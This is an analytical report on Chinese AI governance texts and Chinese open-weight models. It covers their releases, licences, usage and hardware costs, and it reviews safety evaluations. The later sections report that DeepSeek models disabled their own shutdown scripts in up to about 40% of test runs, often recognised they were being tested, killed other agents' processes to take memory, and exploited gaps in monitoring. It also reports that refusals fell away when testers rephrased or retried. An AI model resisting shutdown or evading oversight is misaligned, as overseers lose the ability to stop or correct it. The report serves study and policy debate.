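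In the observation on risk, however, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Sheehan read as a dig at the United States. A government that wanted to restrict open models for safety would have to explain how its restriction differed from the kind Xi was criticising.

### What does 失控 mean?

The official translation of 失控 (shikong) is "loss of control," which is also the term safety researchers use for AI escaping human direction. Specialists disagree over how closely the two meanings match.

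Arcesati thought the phrase probably meant AI systems going wrong. She described it as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. She thought his reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) also supported her reading, since inherent risks include flaws in a model's design.

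Even so, Arcesati did not think the speech showed that China's leaders shared the international safety community's concern with alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal had published an essay on human control. She read it as favouring a wider idea of control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power in a world full of AI.

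Sheehan was more cautious about the phrase. In Chinese policy, he wrote, "loss of control" can refer to state, human or industrial control, and officials have used it to describe AI-run industrial systems going wrong. In the 2010s, the related word "controllable" (可控) loosely meant that the state should control the technology China relied on. The idea of humanity losing control became explicit only in the early 2020s. Yet Sheehan also called the wording striking for the end of a speech aimed largely at developing countries and investors, and thought it could help Chinese researchers who work on the problem.

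The two are closer than they first appear, because both accept that the phrase can include AI escaping human control and both doubt that it means only that. Webster similarly held that the disasters safety researchers fear would certainly be among the things Xi wants to avoid. The narrower technical meaning is also used within China's state institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that CAICT had added a "frontier safety" category to its AI model tests, covering loss of control, deception, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields.

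*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains differing accounts of China's approach to AI safety. Paul Triolo called Xi's comments on safety groundbreaking and recalled a leading safety researcher joking that they "could have been written by me". But people close to China's regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he found loss of control largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI laboratories. Both accounts can be right, because officials and companies may not yet be doing what a leader calls for in a speech. Graylin's evidence concerns current practice, so it does not settle what Xi meant.

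The choice of meaning affects what the sentence implies for open release:

- If 失控 means that the state loses control, publishing weights is itself a partial loss, because the Chinese government cannot supervise copies that people run abroad.
- If it means that an industrial system malfunctions, openness matters little. A factory that runs its own copy can switch it off as easily as it could a hosted model, and perhaps more easily.
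- If it means that people can no longer steer or stop an AI system, open release makes recovery harder, because nobody can shut down every copy.

Xi did not choose between these meanings or mention published models in connection with any of them. He did say that precautions should increase with progress. In Sheehan's more literal translation, he said roughly that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve measures against loss of control. A developer could turn that principle into a rule for releases, with stricter checks for more capable models, but Xi did not propose one himself.

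### Guardrails in the chair's statement

The chair's statement comes closer than the speech to naming a duty for developers of frontier models. In point 8, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference warned that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It asked leading AI companies worldwide to conduct research prudently, equip large language models with "necessary guardrails" and ensure "the safe deployment of frontier models". Those companies would naturally include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

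Whether point 8 covers open release depends on what "deployment" means. In a broad sense, a company deploys a model when it releases it to the public in any form. Publishing a frontier model's weights would then have to be safe too, and a company could hardly ensure that without testing what the model can do once someone removes its refusals. In the narrower and more usual sense, deploying a model means putting it into service. A company that ran a well-protected chatbot could then satisfy point 8 and publish the same model's weights without any further check.

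The word "guardrails" raises a similar problem because it covers filters and refusal training, neither of which reliably remains effective after open release. The statement does not call for guardrails that would remain effective after release.

The phrase "in a responsible manner", in point 3, still had no definition two years after China's government first used it. Developers could not easily borrow a definition either. Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices differed widely between developers and between countries, and that there were no commonly adopted standards. The phrase implies that open-source release can be irresponsible, but under the statement only the developer decides when it is. A company may choose caution, but it also has commercial reasons to publish.

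The statement is specific about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, often with access to other software). Point 9 calls for clear limits on what an agent may decide, ways to trace its behaviour, and warnings of risk. It also calls for stronger "endogenous security capacity", meaning protection built into the system itself, which could be released with a model's published weights. The statement has no comparable list for open models, although anyone can turn one into an agent and leave out the tracing.

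In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026), Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued that the statement balances innovation and regulation rather than treating them as an either-or choice. He cited open-source communities and "AI+" as examples of innovation, and laws, monitoring, guardrails and traceable conduct as examples of regulation. He also saw the statement as a sign that governance is moving from principles towards concrete objects and stages.

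His description of the statement is accurate, and its wording on agents and critical infrastructure supports the point about concreteness. However, the balance is between two groups of policies. A government could pursue both vigorously, funding open-source communities and policing hosted services, and still have no view on whether a particular model's weights should be public. Governance could also become concrete at the release stage, which the statement does not address.

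### The plans and WAICO

The NDRC's cooperation plan puts openness and safety under separate headings, with three others between them in the list Xinhua published. The open-source part does include a general idea of safety, since China Daily reported that it aims for a "secure, and well-governed" ecosystem. But an ecosystem could count as well governed because it has clear licences, honest maintainers and a way to settle disputes, and the summaries give no sign that anyone would review a model before it joined. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's collection, quoted another phrase from the plan about contributing "global public scientific goods to the Global South", which also concerns what to share rather than what to check beforehand.

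The ethics action plan treats open source as a way to spread tools that make AI safer, whereas openness is usually seen as a source of risk. China's industry ministry helped to guide the plan, which also came out on July 17, 2026. According to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan supports open-source technologies for explaining how AI reaches its results, protecting privacy and reducing bias. Nothing here suggests that a published model could itself be dangerous.

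Two other measures in the ethics plan could matter more for open weights. The first is ethical oversight throughout AI's life cycle. Once a model is published, its developer can't see much of how it is used, so effective oversight would have to begin before release or pass to whoever runs the model next. The second is clarifying the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI. Open release makes this hard because the developer, the person who removes the model's refusals and the attacker may be three different parties. CADE's summary does not mention a rule for dividing responsibility among them, though such a rule would give developers a reason to consider the risks before publishing.

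WAICO's aims include capacity-building, an open-source ecosystem and the exchange of good practice in governance, according to ASPI, which cites People's Daily. Members could use that exchange to agree on how to test open models, since many will depend on these models and few can test them alone. But the stated aims do not give WAICO this task or the power to delay a release.

### Do general safety clauses cover open models?

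On a charitable reading, the safeguards in these texts cover open models, because diplomatic texts are general and a rule about "AI" includes open models unless the drafters exclude them. The 2025 plan's call for risk assessment and Xi's demand for human control therefore apply to open and closed models alike. A government that asks for openness and safety in the same speech presumably wants openness to be safe. On this view, detailed rules belong in technical standards and national law, and it would be unreasonable to expect them from a head of state.

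This argument is partly right. The texts do not exempt open models from safety, and China's government acknowledges danger while promoting openness. Anyone pressing Chinese developers to test their models before publishing them could quote these texts in support.

On the stricter reading, the question is what a developer would have to do differently. Suppose a company finds, a week before publication, that its new model can break into well-defended networks without help. The texts call for risk assessment, guardrails and traceability. The company has just assessed the risk, has trained the model to refuse such requests, and keeps records for its own chatbot. It could still publish weights from which an attacker could strip the refusals within hours. The texts contain no instruction to wait, to offer the model only as a hosted service, or to ask anyone's permission.

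Diplomatic language is general, but that does not fully explain the gap. The same chair's statement is quite specific about agents, and the APEC members encouraged open-source models *with strong safeguards* in a single clause. China's government could have used one sentence to ask developers to test a frontier model with its refusals removed before publishing the weights, and to withhold the weights if the result was dangerous. That sentence could still have left the details to national law.

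Some specialists expect such conditions. Kristy Loke, writing alongside Graylin and Triolo, expected China to keep exploring risk tiers, pre-deployment testing, disclosure and post-deployment monitoring for open-weight models. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. These forecasts are based partly on Xi's tone and may prove right, but his speech does not state these conditions.

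The charitable reading therefore holds for the aims of these texts but not for their procedures. They aim for safety in open models as in all others, but they set no test for the decision to publish a model and put no authority in charge of it, although this is the last point at which a developer can prevent misuse of an open model. Choosing an authority may be hard even within China. In Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), a podcast recorded in Beijing after the conference, the speakers treated it as an open question whether China's internet regulator, the NDRC or some new body is responsible for AI safety.

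## Which Chinese weights have been released, and who can use them?

China's international texts leave the decision to publish a model with its developer. Since January 2025, four Chinese companies have repeatedly published theirs: DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Alibaba, a large e-commerce and cloud-computing group that makes the Qwen models; Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes Kimi; and Z.AI, which began at Tsinghua University and makes GLM. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), found more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful models openly.

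### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched o1, a closed model from OpenAI, on tests of mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), while OpenAI charged $60 for an early version of o1 (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

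The models then grew quickly. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, DeepSeek's April 2026 flagship has 1.6 trillion parameters. That is more than twice as many as R1. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the model was the best open model on general knowledge and matched the leading closed models on many reasoning tests. Z.AI followed in June with GLM-5.2. Paying subscribers got the model three days before Z.AI published the weights, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026).

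Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, the day before WAIC opened, and published the weights on July 27. The Beijing Municipal Government had already called the model open-source on July 18, in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), before the public could download it.

Most of these are mixture-of-experts models. Their weights form many groups, called experts, and each model uses only a few experts for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to *Kimi K3*, the Moonshot AI page that accompanies the weights.

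| Model | Weights published | Parameters (active per token) | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | April 29, 2025 | Eight models, from 0.6 to 235 billion | Apache 2.0 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | July 11, 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Modified MIT | Meinhardt and colleagues |
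| GLM-4.5 | July 28, 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | MIT | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 23, 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | MIT | NVIDIA |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | 753 billion (40 billion) | MIT | Willison |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Kimi K3 License | Moonshot AI |

For each of the four 2025 releases, the developer also published code, the model's architecture and a technical report. The report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety tests, and DeepSeek later added 12 pages on safety to a peer-reviewed paper about R1. Moonshot released K3 with a technical report and some of its infrastructure technology, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Neither account lists training data among the released materials. DeepSeek did disclose that it trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion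 tokens, according to model documentation cited by SemiAnalysis, but outsiders cannot tell from that total what the model learned from.

The MIT and Apache licences, which replaced stricter terms, let anyone use, alter and resell a model with very few conditions. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Moonshot's licence for K2 added one requirement to the MIT text, that the largest commercial products display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

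Moonshot AI attached much stricter terms to K3. A business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Companies can still use K3 internally for free. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A telephone company in a poorer country that charged local universities for hosted access to K3 might also need an agreement, because the revenue of its whole corporate group counts toward the threshold. The licence requires users to obey the law but does not specifically ban dangerous uses.

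### Strong models that stayed closed

Alibaba publishes many small and medium-sized Qwen models but has usually kept its largest, the Max series, on its own servers. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* listed four closed Max releases between September 2025 and July 2026. In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the downloadable version is more limited than the hosted one, which also accepts images and video. The downloadable version handles only text and cannot take in a full million tokens at once.

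Alibaba again kept its next flagship closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that the company launched Qwen4-Max on November 16 as a hosted service only. PyTorchKR (2026), in the Korean developers' forum post *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, wrote that Alibaba had promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models but had not mentioned releasing Max's weights. Z.AI also kept GLM-5V-Turbo, which works with images, closed.

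Some Chinese models that people can download may be stronger than the closed ones. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that people could download it. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that at launch only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. Alibaba's own charts for Qwen4-Max also suggest that closed models are not always stronger. Stan reported that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on a test of command-line work and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, though Alibaba said its model beat K3.1 Pro on some coding tests.

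### Why companies give their weights away

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Interconnected credited this openness with much of Moonshot's rise, since hardly anyone in the United States had heard of the company before programmers began to use its models. Moonshot also has too few computers to serve everyone who wants Kimi, and some customers refuse to send their data to a Chinese company. Other firms can serve both groups if they have the weights, and the K3 licence lets Moonshot collect a share of the revenue.

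Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, has a different reason: a company that starts with a free Qwen model may later pay Alibaba to host or adapt it. DeepSeek and Z.AI have no large cloud business, and DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies instead. Meinhardt and colleagues added that researchers gain standing among their peers by publishing, and that successful open models put pressure on rivals to follow. Baidu, a Chinese search company whose chief executive had long argued for closed models, published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

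It is unclear whether any of this will pay for the training of ever larger models. Taboga argued that most customers buy a complete service, including software tools, search, reliable hosting and a contract, and that published weights are only one part of it. A company with a cloud platform or a large user base can make money from the other parts, but one that sells little besides its models may lose customers whenever a rival publishes a better model.

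Share prices offer some support for this. In the days around K3's launch, shares in Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) fell 35.1% and those of MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, fell 17.1%, while Alibaba's fell less than 1%. Taboga cautioned that company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed war between the United States and Iran also affected markets.

The commercial case for openness may last longer for small models than for flagships, because small models cost less to train and still bring users to a company's paid products. Alibaba has already returned to selling access to its flagships, and Moonshot has started to charge the larger businesses that resell its own. Meinhardt and colleagues also warned that Beijing could stop supporting openness, for example after a serious AI incident.

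### How much people use them

Downloads are a rough measure of how much people use open models, since someone may download a model and never use it. Meinhardt and colleagues reported that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63% of the new modified models on the site were versions of Chinese ones, and people who publish a modified version have at least worked with the model.

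Another indicator is traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to many models. Taboga estimated that closed models from the four leading American companies handled 62% of this traffic in January 2026 and 23% in July. The rest went to open models from all countries and to other closed models, so the Chinese share in July was below 77%.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) looked for evidence of use in science by searching 21 million full-text articles, published up to June 2026, for the names of language models. Software trained on labelled examples then separated the papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, with about 89% accuracy. This left some 157,000 papers from 2023 onwards. Dunivin focused mainly on "single-family" papers, which used models from only one family, because their authors had to choose a tool. Authors who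 compare many models tend to include both open and closed ones anyway.

Among papers using a single model family, 22.0% used Qwen in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's GPT models still led with 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023, and Llama's share was also falling. Open-weight models of any origin appeared in 44.0% of these papers, and Chinese families made up 60.5% of that open-weight use, so about 27% of the papers used a Chinese open model.

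Much of this use took place in China. After adjusting for date and field of research, Dunivin estimated that a paper with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open model in 2026. For papers with no visible link to China, the chance was 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023. Authors at Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to use open models from elsewhere, so Dunivin concluded that their higher use of Chinese models did not reflect a general preference for open models. However, Dunivin could establish an author's country for only about 40% of the Qwen papers from 2026, which leaves a large gap in the comparison.

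These figures show that Chinese models have spread abroad, but we can't tell much from them about whether the models reach poorer countries, which China's government says openness should make possible. Dunivin's 9.2% covers researchers in both richer and poorer countries, including Germany and Ghana. Meinhardt and colleagues thought that cheap models of adequate quality would appeal to low- and middle-income countries, but gave examples rather than numbers. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, has marketed DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, but this doesn't show how many people there use them.

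### The cost of running a free model

Anyone may download Kimi K3 for free, but few can run it. A model runs at a reasonable speed only if its weights fit in the memory of GPUs, the specialised chips that run most AI systems. The memory required is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, but they can compress it to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

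Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released alongside Qwen3.8-Max, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. ApX's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for an A100, a common data-centre GPU, and 24 gigabytes for an RTX 4090, a gaming card. The full version of the Qwen model would therefore fit on one A100, and the compressed version on one RTX 4090.

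Moonshot distributes K3 in a format that already uses about half a byte per parameter. At that size, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes, but the download is 1,560 gigabytes, presumably because some of the numbers take more space. Holding the model in memory would require at least 20 of those data-centre GPUs or 65 of the gaming cards, not counting the extra memory that each conversation uses. At the same level of compression, K3 needs roughly 100 times as much memory as the small Qwen model.

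The mixture-of-experts design does not remove this requirement. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but all the experts have to be ready because the next token may need different ones. A user could keep some experts on slower storage, but answers would take much longer. The number of parameters can also be a misleading guide to download size. GLM-5.2 has about a quarter as many parameters as K3, yet its download is almost as large, at 1,510 gigabytes, because Z.AI stores each parameter in two bytes.

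Even Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because demand exceeded its capacity. Hardware may be one reason why researchers prefer Qwen, which comes in many small sizes. Among papers in Dunivin's 2026 sample that used a single model family, 3,544 used Qwen and 19 used Kimi. K3 was not yet available, but K2 was. Notebookcheck, a technology review site, advised businesses to have at least 16 data-centre GPUs before downloading K2.

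People without such equipment can rent access to a hosted copy. Taboga found that running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, compared with $712 for GLM-5.2 and $5,631 for Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model from the American company Anthropic. When any company may host a model, competition tends to push its price towards the cost of renting GPUs. The K3 licence weakens this effect because larger hosts first need an agreement with Moonshot.

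### What a poorer country gains

A university can host and adapt small Qwen models locally. Alibaba reports that Qwen3 works in 119 languages. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its flagship model, although Singapore is rich and has engineers who can do the work.

Downloaded weights also protect users from losing access. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models to citizens in June 2026, the day before Z.AI launched GLM-5.2, and Anthropic suspended access to one of the two. SemiAnalysis reports that Z.AI advertised its model as having "no regional limits".

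Independence is harder with the largest models. A government that cannot afford the hardware has to use someone else's, and if it rents from Huawei, it depends on a different foreign company. Without the training data, it also cannot check what went into the model.

Users abroad have no formal say in the design either. Meinhardt and colleagues noted that Chinese content rules affect how developers choose training data and train their models. Users can remove much of the resulting political censorship by fine-tuning, but by then the developer has made the main choices, including the model's size, which largely determines who can afford to run it.

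## How risky are the Chinese models already released?

Anyone with enough hardware can now run Chinese models that compete with the best American ones. The danger depends on what the models can do, whether they comply with harmful requests, and how often people use them to cause harm. Government testers have compared Chinese and American models on the same hacking tasks, but there is much less public evidence about biological and chemical weapons risks.

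### Kimi K3 and cyberattacks

The most detailed public test of a Chinese flagship model's hacking skills appeared on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights of the model tested, Kimi K3. AISI ran the test with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested K3 on two kinds of task.

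In one test, the testers gave K3 a known software flaw and asked for a working exploit, code that uses the flaw to attack a computer. All 41 flaws came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University, and were in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. An attacker has to get through several stages, from making the program crash to running any code they like on the victim's machine, and a model earns credit for the early stages. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for cyberattacks in June, scored 24%. The Decoder noted that neither model ever reached the last stage.

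The other task, called The Last Ones, was to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Flaws fully exploited (of 41) | Average progress through the network (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 11 |
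| Kimi K3 | 0 | 17 |
| Most capable US closed models | 20 on average | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Even a 10% rate would be useful to attackers who can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would give roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one success.

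In a real network, however, the failed attempts would probably set off alarms. The simulation had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for triggering alerts, and its designers had deliberately left a route to the end. The two agencies concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone first gets it inside and directs it to attack.

The scores overstate the advantage of using an American model for an attack. The testers measured the closed models' maximum capability by switching off the safeguards around them, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. An attacker who could not get past Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters might therefore have done better with K3, the weaker model.

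The agencies called their results preliminary. They ran only a selection of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. CAISI is also part of a government that competes with China over AI and has an interest in showing an American lead. But ExploitBench is public, so Moonshot or anyone else with the hardware can repeat that test on the published weights.

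### How many months behind?

AISI has also measured the gap between open and closed models in months. For each open model, it looked for a closed one that performed about as well and compared their release dates. Its July 2026 analysis covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Both models made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that call for ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

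That range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro matched a model five months older on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyberattacks, so its lag there must have been longer than seven months. CAISI tested V4-Pro in April on a wider range of skills and put it about eight months behind. The two agencies agree more closely on GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likened its cyber skills to those of Opus 4.6 and its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

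AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, partly because it has fewer simulated networks. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. If planning was the obstacle, a model might improve quickly once its users built better software around it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

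A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would take, and requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. At that rate of doubling, a model four to seven months behind would manage tasks between a third and just over half as long as those the leading models could manage. However, whatever the leading models can do now may be available for download within a year.

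In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. On that estimate, a downloadable model with similar skills would have appeared between September and November.

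K3 fell well short of that level in July, and AISI had warned that its measurements could not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is more likely to reach that level, given its high score on a broad index of ability. But such an index is a poor guide to hacking ability, and the July results do not cover K3.1 Pro.

The change since 2025 is easier to establish. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model when CAISI tested it, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber skills and mathematics. Eight months later, Moonshot had a model that could occasionally hack through an entire simulated network without help.

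### Biological and chemical weapons

On November 25, 2026, Concordia AI published the broadest recent test of a single Chinese model, V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek released on August 13 as an update of V4-Pro. The test covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For comparison, Concordia also tested the April version of V4-Pro, Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

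Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026), a Swedish article about the test, reported that in all five areas Concordia rated V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading closed models and the best open ones. The main risks were in cyberattacks and biology. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

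The result is reassuring about V4 Pro but less so about Chinese models as a group, because the stronger open models in the comparison were also Chinese. It does not show how much practical help any of them would give someone trying to make a weapon.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. The report puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. If the lag in biology is similar, open models will reach the same level within a year of the closed ones, unless their developers keep the relevant material out of the training data. Even with good answers about laboratory work, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practice.

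### How readily the models comply

The Chinese models rarely refuse to help with hacking, which makes them more useful to criminals. Safeguards hardly impeded AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly when it involved reverse-engineering a program, but the testers got round this by trying again a few times. CAISI described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

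Hacking requests are an awkward test of a model's safeguards, because security staff need help with many of the same tasks. People have fewer innocent reasons to ask for help with a biological weapon, so tests that cover other dangers are more informative. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI, an American research group, found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

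Concordia's test of the August version supports this. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script in 40% of Safety*, reported that the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adjusted their requests in response to its refusals, as a persistent attacker would. Adding guardrails (protections placed around the model) recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest recovery in biology.

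These figures probably understate how easily someone could misuse a downloaded copy. Concordia tested the model through an API, so it could vary its prompts but couldn't modify the model itself. Concordia warned, "Lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk."

It also found the August version much safer than the April one. Better refusals protect people who use DeepSeek's own service and may deter casual misuse of the downloaded model. But people who already have the April weights can keep using them.

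DeepSeek's earlier record on safety testing is uneven. It published its safety tests of R1 in the journal *Nature* in 2025. But according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, it did not appear to have done any safety testing before releasing its V3.2 model late that year. Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro 0813 was more thorough, but came out 15 weeks after the model.

DeepSeek paid for that assessment, which gave Concordia a reason to be lenient. Concordia also has ties to Z.AI, its partner on the open-release framework. But DeepSeek and Concordia agreed the fee in advance, regardless of the outcome, and according to Concordia, DeepSeek did not review, change or block the findings. The payment therefore gives little reason to doubt the assessment's unfavorable findings, but somewhat more reason to want a second opinion on its finding that the model's capabilities are low.

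### What happened in the shutdown tests

Refusal tests measure whether a model helps someone do harm, while tests for loss of control measure whether it works against the people in charge of it. In its test for loss of control, Concordia gave V4 Pro 0813 a job in a work environment that contained a shutdown script, a short program that would switch the model off when the job was finished. The model could edit the script.

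Faisal reported that it disabled the script in 40% of the relevant runs without guardrails and in 12% with DeepSeek's guardrails on. The 40% figure is more relevant to a downloaded copy, which runs without those guardrails.

Both percentages come from a situation that the testers built to provoke a conflict between finishing a job and being switched off, so they are not rates for everyday use. Their precision depends on the number of runs, which Concordia's public summary does not give. For example, a result of 40% would be compatible with a true rate of about 23% to 59% if it came from 25 runs, or about 31% to 50% if it came from 100.

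Concordia found signs that the model recognised the test in 80% of the runs without guardrails, which makes the results harder to interpret. A model might treat an obvious test as a puzzle in which disabling the script is the expected move, but leave real controls alone. Or it might behave better when it detects a test than it does in ordinary work, in which case 40% would be too low. Concordia called the behaviour an early warning, and cautioned against treating the scores as a direct guide to the real world or as proof that the model intended to survive.

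A month earlier, another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, had found similar behaviour in a different DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017. Fangcun AI is a Beijing safety group with members trained at Tsinghua University. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reported that the model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of runs when the testers only warned it that it would be stopped. When they told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to between 2% and 2.56%. In some runs the model also ended other AI agents' processes to free up memory for itself.

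The 39% and 40% figures are probably close by coincidence, since the models and set-ups differed. Fangcun's comparison is more informative because the behaviour largely went away when the testers changed the instructions. This suggests that the model disabled the script mostly because it prioritised finishing its task and had no clear instruction that stopping mattered more. A fixed tendency to stay on would presumably have been harder to remove with one sentence.

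That explanation is only partly comforting, because people who deploy agents may forget the instruction, and people who want an unstoppable agent will leave it out. Even with the instruction, the model would still fail in about 2% of such situations. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) also reported that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, although its safety controls were stronger than those of earlier versions.

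Fangcun has its own interests. Stan reported that Tencent, a DeepSeek competitor, worked with Fangcun to test one of its models in November. Still, Fangcun and Concordia both found that a DeepSeek model would sometimes disable a shutdown script, even though DeepSeek paid one of them and the other was independent of it.

These tests show more about badly designed controls than about an AI escaping. An operator cannot rely on an off switch that the agent can edit, but can put the control where the agent has no access, such as on a separate machine that ends the process. Neither test showed a model defeating such a control. Concordia also found that V4 Pro had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly. A model would need those abilities, as well as the inclination and the opportunity, for people to lose control in the sense that Bengio and colleagues defined. The shutdown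 tests offer some evidence of the inclination.

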